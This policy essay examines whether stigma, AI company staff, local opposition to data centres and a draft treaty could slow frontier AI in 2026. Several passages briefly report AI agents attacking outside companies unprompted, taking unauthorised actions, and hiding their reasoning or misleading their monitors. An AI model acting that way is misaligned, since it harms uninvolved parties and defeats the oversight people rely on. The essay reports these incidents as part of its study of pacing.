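The taboo did not prevent the first gene-edited births, which came six years after the invention of CRISPR and only three after Huang's paper. Nobody has confirmed another birth since the third child. Stigma, law, medical risk and weak demand have all discouraged further births, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect is due to stigma.

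Medical risk could explain most of the gap, because a careful company would have waited even if nobody had disapproved. In 2020 the geneticist Dieter Egli and colleagues used CRISPR on embryos with a mutation that causes blindness. About half the embryos failed to repair the cut properly, and some lost large pieces of DNA or had damage to a whole chromosome. In June 2026 Egli's team reported better results with base editing, which nicks one strand of the DNA instead of cutting through both. They changed two genes without that kind of damage, but some embryos had a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Egli warned that the method was not ready for patients.

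Few parents need gene editing. *Gene-edited babies are the future* argues that clinics can already prevent most serious inherited diseases by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Nucleus charges $9,999 for its screening service, which more than 165 clinics offer. Cloning offers most would-be parents even less, and the difficulty of cloning monkeys suggests that early attempts on people would have gone badly.

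Laws help to prevent this work, but they have gaps. Up to 26 of the 96 countries in the 2020 survey lacked an outright ban, and Denecke expected the first customers to travel to places with loose rules on fertility treatment. Tie has pointed to American state laws that let patients try unapproved treatments, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Where the authorities keep control, they can stop someone whom colleagues have failed to dissuade by refusing approval. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov argued publicly for editing embryos to prevent deafness, but he had not obtained approval and did not go ahead.

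Stigma probably had most of its effect through these other barriers, by helping to produce the laws and scaring off investors, and this did not require much public disgust. In a Chinese survey published in 2019, more than 60% of respondents supported gene editing to treat adults and children, while nearly 70% opposed it for purposes such as raising IQ. So far the taboo may have delayed reckless attempts by several years and careful ones by very little. It will be harder to maintain if base editing becomes safe enough for a respectable clinic to use, because the norm that scientists agreed on in 2015 was partly a promise to wait until editing was safe.

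### What is different about frontier AI

Frontier AI is far more profitable than embryo editing, so investors would give up more by staying away from it. The embryo-editing company Preventive raised nearly $30 million, whereas the leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on research. Embryo editing is an uncertain business with few customers, while AI is one of the largest industries in the world.

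The forbidden act is also much clearer in medicine than in AI. Transferring an edited embryo to a womb is a distinct step, which scientists could condemn while accepting nearly all the research leading up to it. AI work has no such boundary, and if campaigners condemned only the release or misuse of a dangerous model, companies could continue the research that a slowdown is meant to delay.

The only difference that favours a stigma on AI is the number of people the work requires. A taboo on gene-edited babies fails if one small team and one clinic ignore it, as happened in Shenzhen. Frontier AI takes a large organisation and many chips, so it could slow down even if only some of the people involved refused to work on it. However, a small profession whose members meet at the same conferences can agree on a norm more easily than a large industry can.

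Armies have also had little use for cloned or edited babies, who would take 18 years to grow up. The Chinese government could imprison He Jiankui without giving up anything it needed for defence. Governments that see AI as a source of military power would give up much more by imprisoning its developers.

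## What AI company staff did in 2026

The AI industry has no taboo like the one on gene-edited babies, but its staff began to talk about their work differently in the second half of 2026. More than a thousand publicly asked for the means to slow the work, and some senior researchers said publicly that it might kill everyone. Most of these people kept building frontier AI. The year is therefore better evidence about whether staff can change a company's plans than about whether shame can make them leave.

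### The July letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, the same month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked outside companies. Its signers warned that once AI automates AI research, capabilities might advance too fast for people to understand or control the results. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow all of them together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

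akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signers at the end of the first day.

| Employer | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |
| Total | 1,134 | 100% |

The number of signers had risen to 1,376 by August, when Deseret News (2026) published an opinion piece about the letter. Some signers, including a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, don't do research, but many are very senior. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and a Google vice-president in charge of AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter.

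Given how much support the letter had from company leaders, signing it was not an act of rebellion. The AI employees also promised nothing about their own work, whereas signers of the pledge against the Strategic Defense Initiative gave up a source of research money. Yet 267 of the letter's first 1,134 signers stayed anonymous, including some at the two companies that endorsed it. Some may dislike publicity, but their anonymity is consistent with the survey in which many AI workers said that raising concerns felt risky.

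The obvious criticism is that the signers asked for too little, and asked the wrong people. They could have asked their own employers to slow down, or offered to stop work if other companies' staff did the same. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but added a comment that the companies should start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist and chief research officer had signed, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. The letter required so little that this did not contradict it.

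The open letter's defenders value it mainly for what it revealed. Schulman thought it would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed, meaning everyone would know that everyone else had seen the need. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years, partly because it proved that such a statement could attract so much support. This is a reasonable defence if people had kept quiet because they thought they were alone. A demand to stop training would probably have attracted far fewer signatures, and the companies would hardly have endorsed it. But common knowledge only makes later action easier and doesn't guarantee it.

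### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, in early September, Jacob Coxon, one of the signers at Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the company. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were caught in a race because they believed no rival would be as careful.

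People had resigned from AI companies over safety before, particularly from Google. Coxon's case was unusual partly because he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He could therefore say that he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's technology, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. His post had more than 115 million views by about the next day.

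Coxon's short stay also limited what he could reveal. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, found his interviews underwhelming and wanted harder evidence of what he had seen inside. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also thought excessive fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped to justify pressing on. An outsider could make the same judgement about incentives. Employees who know more have usually stayed longer, so they tend to have more shares to lose.

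Two of Coxon's senior colleagues supported his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

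These statements count against Holly Elmore's view that jobs at AI companies keep people quiet, at least for well-known safety researchers at a company that tolerates such talk. They also show that the change in norms was limited, since an employee could now say publicly that the company's product might end humanity and keep working there. Geoffrey Miller's campaign would need colleagues to find that combination intolerable. Hubinger and Marks would presumably reply that their safety work is the reason to stay.

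### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Less than a week after Coxon's post, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. He thought extra time had become useful because current models were a far better source of evidence.

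Amodei set out three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

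Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever other companies did, and was working with such evaluators by November. That step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow AI development. The other two steps, much like the July letter, depend on rivals and governments.

### The delayed training run

Pressure from staff grew during the autumn. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. Researchers described models that hid their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them about it. Some staff thought the problem could be solved, while others went far beyond the July letter and wanted the companies to stop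 training new models altogether.

Another idea under discussion was to keep the best models inside the companies. That would restrict their use without slowing research, and the models could still help build their successors. Anthropic's spokesperson rejected this as a solution, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said the company had delayed the training of a recent model.

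Amodei gave the details six days later in his second essay on pacing, which also proposed a legal waiting period. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. The company had decided that it needed better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights before it trained the next generation, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. In Anton Leicht's terms, this is a safety gate rather than a speed limit, and Anthropic itself decides when it has passed.

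Anthropic also reassigned staff. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that improve its models to alignment and security, and was now moving more than 100 others. This second move took more than 100 times as many people off capabilities work as Coxon's resignation did, but its direct effect on the pace of progress is probably modest. If those 100 people were a tenth of the company's capabilities researchers, which is only a guess, Whitfill and colleagues' formula implies a delay of about nine days.

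### Whether staff pressure caused the delay

The order of events suggests that employees pushed Amodei, the chief executive, into acting. Coxon resigned, senior colleagues backed him, and within a week Amodei was calling for a slowdown. The September essay used the letter's title phrase and linked to the letter. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, and that they did so partly because of growing concern like that in the letter.

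Amodei gave other reasons in September and November, and did not mention pressure from employees either time. In September he said that two things had convinced him: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked companies that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. In November he said that Anthropic had delayed the run to hold itself to a higher standard, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

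These explanations do not rule out staff pressure, because a company has reasons to present a concession as its own idea. But there are better reasons to doubt that pressure's influence. Amodei had signed the letter himself in July, before Coxon resigned, so he already wanted the means to slow down. A plan that commits a company to admitting outside evaluators usually takes more than a few days to prepare, though Coxon's post may have hastened its publication. Above all, the staff and their chief executive had watched the same incidents and acceleration, so they could have reached similar conclusions independently at the same time.

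On 4 September, a few days before Coxon's post, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI also called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, in a statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls in Washington for restrictions on AI were growing by late November. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as a demonstration of the law he wanted.

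The link between staff pressure and the delay is therefore plausible but unproved. Internal records could settle much of the question by showing when managers first discussed a delay, whether anyone in the pretraining team had threatened to leave, and whether the security problems alone would have delayed the run. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that a chief executive who wants to slow down needs employees who will accept the consequences, and that the letter indicated to Amodei that hundreds of his would.

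### How large a six-week delay is

Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If "a few" means three, six weeks is almost half the gap between American companies. It is an eighth to a quarter of their lead over Chinese companies.

Anthropic will not lose the full six weeks, because it is continuing its smaller experiments. Amodei expects these to make up some of the delay, but far from all of it. In Eli Lifland's model, the recovery is much greater, and the net delay to later milestones is two or three days. The table compares three possibilities with leads of different lengths. The middle column assumes, as an illustration, that Anthropic recovers a third of the lost time.

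| Lead over the nearest rival | Lose all six weeks | Lose four weeks | Lose three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 138% of the lead | 92% | 10% |
| 3 months | 46% | 31% | 3% |
| 6 months | 23% | 15% | 2% |
| 12 months | 12% | 8% | 1% |

The top row may be the relevant one, because *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month when it most needs time for safety research. If so, a full six-week delay would put it behind.

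One company acting alone can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead, unless its rivals learn from its models or decide to slow down too. If Anthropic leads by ten weeks and is delayed by six, the most capable model in the world arrives six weeks late. If it leads by two weeks and is delayed by six, a rival takes the lead and the most capable model arrives only two weeks late. If Anthropic is not in the lead, its delay does not hold back the frontier at all.

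A six-week delay also sets Anthropic back further than it used to. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At the old rate, with time horizons doubling every seven months, the tasks a model could handle would be about 13% shorter if it were six weeks behind. If horizons now double twice as fast, they would be about 24% shorter. Safety researchers still get only six weeks, though the hundred colleagues joining them should help.

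Some readers doubted that the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks training them further anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose such a trick. Outsiders cannot tell now, but the records of chip use that Larsen and Dean propose would show whether the company's research chips had been doing less capabilities work.

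### Whether the companies gain from slowing down

In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that slower progress at the frontier would also help the leading companies strategically, by giving them time to deal with the imbalances from rapid progress. An agreement among them could also protect their positions and save each of them money on the race. Shultz, as his title suggests, doubts that the industry is sincere.

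The financial timing encourages suspicion, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned, and a warning that a product is almost too powerful to control also advertises it. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. The following week, the share price fell below the original $83, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. On 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay, the price rose 15.9% to $106.45.

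Investors did not punish the company that day, but they may have been reacting to other news or to other parts of the essay, and some could have read about the delay in Axios the week before. One day's trading cannot show that slowing down is profitable. If it were profitable, the companies would have less need for a law or an agreement to make them slow down.

The charge of self-interest is also stronger against some measures than others. A company that asks the government to slow everyone gives up little, because it keeps its position relative to competitors, whereas one that delays its own model while OpenAI and Google continue risks losing customers. By that test, Anthropic's training delay is better evidence of sincerity than either the letter or the September essay, but the sacrifice is small compared with the danger Amodei describes. Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal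 to a driver lost in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the November essay, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50.

### Recruitment

Amodei claims that employees already influence AI companies by choosing where to work. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

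This is an employer's account of its own success, with no figures to test it. The mechanism is believable because talented researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But its effect is nearly the opposite of a stigma on frontier AI, because the company with the best reputation attracts more researchers, who help it build stronger models. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both. A preference for careful employers can spread safety practices through the industry without taking anyone out of it, and it may even make frontier work more attractive to people who would otherwise have doubts.

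A real change in recruitment would appear in the number of qualified applicants for each job, the share of offers that candidates refuse, and the rate at which experienced staff leave. Signatures and social media posts do not measure these. Pay might also rise, since companies usually have to pay more for work that people are ashamed of, but rising pay alone would prove little because companies also raise salaries when they are competing to grow. The most useful comparison would be between capabilities and safety jobs at the same company before and after September 2026, because a general boom or slump in AI hiring would affect both.

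### Why staff have influence, and how they could lose it

Researchers have more influence than most employees because a frontier training run depends on a fairly small number of people with rare experience. They learned much of what they know about keeping a run on course through practice, and could not easily write it down for a replacement. The first-day signers of the July letter included OpenAI's head of pretraining systems and several others who work on pretraining there. If a group like that refused together to start a run, the company might lose months. The signers made no such threat, so nobody knows how a company would respond.

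One person leaving has much less effect than a joint refusal, since colleagues can usually cover for a single absence. A joint refusal would also have to include staff at several companies, or it would only help rival companies. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, made the same point about the companies, commenting that none was willing to stop alone.

The influence staff have from doing the work is likely to shrink as AI takes over more of it. METR's researchers believed that help from AI already accounted for much of Anthropic's faster progress. A company could increasingly respond to a walkout by running more AI researchers on its chips, and tacit knowledge will protect staff less once AI systems have managed enough training runs themselves.

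Staff may keep their influence as witnesses for longer. If the companies withhold their strongest models from the public, employees and embedded evaluators will be almost the only people who know what those models can do. One defector was enough to expose the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but an AI company with few human researchers would have fewer possible informants. The secrecy agreements that DeepMind's staff want to escape could therefore matter more as the work is automated.

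## Public hostility and the fight over data centres

As AI takes over research, companies depend less on their staff, but they still need data centres, which require land, electricity and permits. Many of the officials who grant permits answer to local voters. In 2026 those voters stopped projects worth many billions of dollars, mostly because of concerns about power bills, water and land. Public disapproval therefore limited computing power without anyone having to shame researchers.

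### What people object to

The clearest recent measure of opinion is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. About a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many felt the same about protecting workers. Only about half felt as strongly about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. President Trump opposes a slowdown mainly because of competition with China, which seems to matter less to the public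 than to the government.

These answers support pacing less than they seem to. The question about speed did not mention the downsides of a slowdown, and "too fast" can refer to many things. A Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders was most worried about losing his job to self-driving trucks. A law requiring a human in the cab might satisfy him without slowing frontier research.

Objections to data centres are more specific. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that 59% of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own community. The disputes are mostly about electricity, water and land, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and new sites often need transmission lines and substations that people also dislike. Tax breaks cause resentment too. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were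 on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion. An organiser there told Ruddock that rural people saw the same politicians closing schools for lack of money and giving billions to data centres.

### Where opponents can stop a project

A developer first needs a site where local rules allow a data centre, which often means asking a city or county to rezone the land. A utility must then agree to supply power. Some developers avoid the long wait for a grid connection by building a gas plant on the site, but this requires an air permit, often from an office under the governor's control. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, adds that states can remove tax breaks, appoint new utility regulators or stop approvals altogether.

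Opponents win most often at the local stage. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that community opposition stopped 16 American projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to a count by the firm Relae. Local governments formally refused seven and used zoning bans against four, and developers withdrew the other five. A county board has only a few members, who live near the residents who object, so a few hundred determined residents can change its vote.

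The national totals depend on what each source counts. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* covers projects that opponents blocked or delayed, while Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations. TechSpot gives Data Center Watch's figures for the following quarter.

| Source of the count | Period in 2026 | What it covers | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
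| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae, in McLaren | July–September | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap News | July–September | Cancelled | Not stated | $130 billion |
| Heatmap News | January–September | Cancelled | Not stated | At least $260 billion |

Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, and Heatmap thinks even that is too low, because only about 60% of projects have a disclosed cost. About half the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled, and another $1 trillion of investment faces serious opposition.

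The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The $260 billion of cancelled projects can't be counted as a third of that year's construction, because they would have taken years to build and some might never have secured funding or electricity.

### Local and state moratoria

A moratorium stops new projects for a time, usually while officials write rules. By October more than 300 local governments had one, but the research firm SemiAnalysis examined the affected projects and found that most of the bans did not cover the project's site or permit, or did not affect its timeline. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, projects in areas with a moratorium came to about 21 gigawatts of power, the usual measure of a data centre's size, and only 2.3 gigawatts were likely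 to be late. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Developers expected to open 38 gigawatts across the country in 2027.

That audit left out Texas, where a statewide pause affects far more capacity. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, stopped new grid approvals and state permits in August and widened the pause in September. Analysts at BloombergNEF estimated that the pause put 20% of the US data centre pipeline at risk, and warned that the risk would grow the longer the pause lasted (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*).

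Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, and Maine's failed by one vote in its House. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) notes that New York later launched the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale (very large) data centres. Governments increasingly act before any developer has applied, which makes it harder for a company to find a site where nobody has considered whether to allow data centres.

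### The November elections

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. Only one town voted in favour of data centres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*, calls the result a major defeat for the technology industry. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that electricity costs and local control were prominent concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also cites pollution.

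Governors' races matter more for compute. Thomas calculates that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Those states account for 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, or 41% of the national total.

| State | Planned capacity | What the governor-elect wants | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 88.4 gigawatts | No new approvals until the state passes protective laws | Republicans hold the state Senate |
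| Ohio | 21.9 gigawatts | A moratorium until data centres meet certain conditions | Republicans hold both chambers |
| Georgia | 20.2 gigawatts | A pause on all new construction | Its length and terms are still open |

All three are Democrats, and their party won widely that night for many reasons, so the results do not prove that data centres decided these races. Thomas also points out that the winners promised pauses and new rules rather than permanent bans. Data centres already under construction across the country, totalling 56.7 gigawatts, are less exposed to such measures.

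Planetizen, the planning website that published McLaren's article, reports that some leading House Democrats now want a national moratorium on new data centres. Their party won both houses of Congress, but Trump could veto such a law. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) quotes him as saying that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

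### How much delay this could cause

Local opposition has come too late to affect most of the data centres due to open in 2027. In the SemiAnalysis report *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) find that builders have already started on about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due that year in the top 20 states. They expect the United States to add another 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, and construction has not begun on most of it.

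These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay, using the rule that AI progress is proportional to the growth of compute. Suppose that compute for frontier AI would normally grow 4.5-fold a year, and that opposition removes a share *s* of it. The delay in years is then the time that growth would need to make up the loss:

delay = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln(4.5)

The local moratoria hold up 2.3 of the 38 gigawatts due in 2027, so *s* is 6% and the delay is 0.04 years, or about two weeks. For 2028, the table compares the missing capacity with the 100.2 gigawatts due over both years. It assumes that the nine states account for 41% of the 2028 additions, their share of all planned capacity.

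| Case | Missing capacity | Share missing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local moratoria, by the end of 2027 | 2.3 gigawatts | 6% | 2 weeks |
| Nine states pause through 2028, and half the projects move elsewhere | 12.8 gigawatts | 13% | 5 weeks |
| Nine states pause through 2028, and no projects move | 25.5 gigawatts | 25% | 10 weeks |
| A national moratorium stops all the 2028 additions | 62.2 gigawatts | 62% | Nearly 8 months |

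Most of the simplifications make the delays look too long. The calculation ignores every data centre that opened before 2027, and it assumes that AI companies' research loses the same share of computing power as every other use. The companies would more likely protect their research by outbidding other tenants for the remaining space or serving fewer customers. The version of the formula that includes human researchers would also shorten each delay by about a quarter. However, new sites hold the newest chips, so losing one removes more computing power than one would estimate from its electricity use, which would lengthen the delays.

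The estimate also holds only if buildings and power are scarcer than chips. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, expect the world to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 and think the shortage could move to chips. If it does, cancelling a building causes no delay, because its chips go to another one. If chips remain plentiful and there are no data centres to run them, they will pile up in warehouses, creating an overhang of unused computing power that can be switched on when the pause ends.

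If AI matches the best human AI researchers in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the state pauses will come too late to have much effect. They would matter much more if AI didn't reach that level until the 2030s.

### Ways for developers to keep building

A developer that cannot build in Ohio can try a friendlier state. Thomas's figures imply that the country has nearly 390 gigawatts of planned capacity, more than six years of construction at the rate Barkin and colleagues expect for 2028. Opponents could block a large share of these projects before developers ran short of sites, though the best sites, those with power available soon, would run out first.

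Companies could also build data centres abroad. On SemiAnalysis's figures, about a quarter of the capacity due in 2027 is already outside the United States. Opposition has spread to Europe, Australia and South Africa, according to TechSpot, and *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports moratoria in many jurisdictions worldwide. But some governments give residents little chance to object. If local opposition elsewhere pushed chips to those countries, American inspectors would find it harder to check how companies used them, which could weaken the more precise limits that supporters of pacing want.

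The simplest response is to give people what they ask for. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants data centres to use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. A rich AI company can meet all these conditions. The extra cost might slow construction slightly, but the finished data centre could still be used to train the same models, and its neighbours would have less reason to complain.

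### The October walkout

Some campaigners are trying to turn this local anger against frontier AI itself. On 20 October protesters in 50 American cities and college campuses demanded a freeze on AI development. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit that organised the protests, was founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions and launched in August, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). In Boston, students planned to leave classes to call for a national freeze and more public oversight, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026).

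Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race, which campaigns on the technology itself. The listed grievances are lost jobs, stolen work, surveillance and climate damage, but the page begins with quotations from AI company staff, including Jacob Coxon's resignation message and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. A much broader movement is therefore using insiders' warnings as its most alarming evidence.

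Only about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, while one petition against a proposed data centre in Tennessee collected more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter. Signing a petition is much easier than leaving work to protest, but the difference suggests that a data centre near people's homes angers far more of them than research in a distant office does.

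Irreplaceable compares its campaign to the June 1982 march in New York, where a million people called for a freeze on nuclear weapons. It says Washington and Moscow then moved away from nuclear war. But President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative nine months after the march, so any restraint the march produced was not immediate.

### Whether broad anger will slow frontier AI

Some people who want a slowdown think a coalition like this is their best chance. Few voters will choose a candidate because of a forecast about superintelligence, but many already dislike AI because of their jobs, their children or their electricity bills. They can support the same restriction without agreeing on why AI is bad. As the anger grows, it hurts politicians to be seen helping AI companies, and regulations accumulate. Opposition to nuclear power and to genetically modified crops in Europe slowed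 both technologies in roughly this way, and people who feared a catastrophe were only part of each movement.

The data centre fight supports part of this argument. Texas and New York had statewide pauses before any state had a research compute cap, and a Republican governor imposed the Texas pause. Public anger produced restrictions faster than years of expert warnings had. It also affected companies that can ignore strangers' contempt, because they need permits to build.

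Critics reply that anger about many things produces rules that are badly aimed at any one of them. A pause on construction blocks data centres for hospital records as well as those for frontier training runs. It may raise the price of compute for safety researchers, and leaves an AI company free to put all its existing chips into capabilities work. Larsen and Dean's research cap is better aimed. They estimate it would gain a year, whereas even pauses in nine states would gain ten weeks at most on the figures above.

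A coalition formed around jobs may also prefer limits on how employers use AI, which would slow research only by reducing AI companies' income. The coalition could also break up if the government persuaded voters that the country was in a race for survival with China. The AP-NORC poll suggests that most Americans do not yet believe this, but a serious foreign threat could change their minds quickly.

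Supporters of precise limits can pursue both approaches, since an angry public could provide the votes for a rule that specialists had written. But it would be hard to keep that public interested once its complaints have been met. When the Texas legislature meets in 2027, it could end the state's pause by settling who pays for power lines and water, without addressing AI research.

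## A draft treaty that limits chips and bans research

Research caps and pauses on data centres leave researchers free to look for better methods. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would restrict both chips and research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using the AI they already had. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as hotlines and information exchanges.

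### Limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they take.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No restriction |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

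The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have been illegal. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the limit low because better methods will produce more capable models from the same amount of computing. The coalition could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

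### Finding and watching the chips

A country that joined would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, register it and put it somewhere inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Smaller clusters might have to move into bigger buildings, where their owners would use them remotely.

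The limit of 16 fits the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at half their top eight-bit speed take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Larger clusters are much faster, so the authors propose registering them first.

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to reach the banned level | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
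| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the largest clusters, but governments would need sales records, interviews with technicians, undercover purchases and informants to find small ones. The last row of the timetable doesn't fit the treaty's 120-day deadline, which suggests the deadline is unrealistic for small clusters.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell countries outside the treaty AI chips or the equipment for making them.

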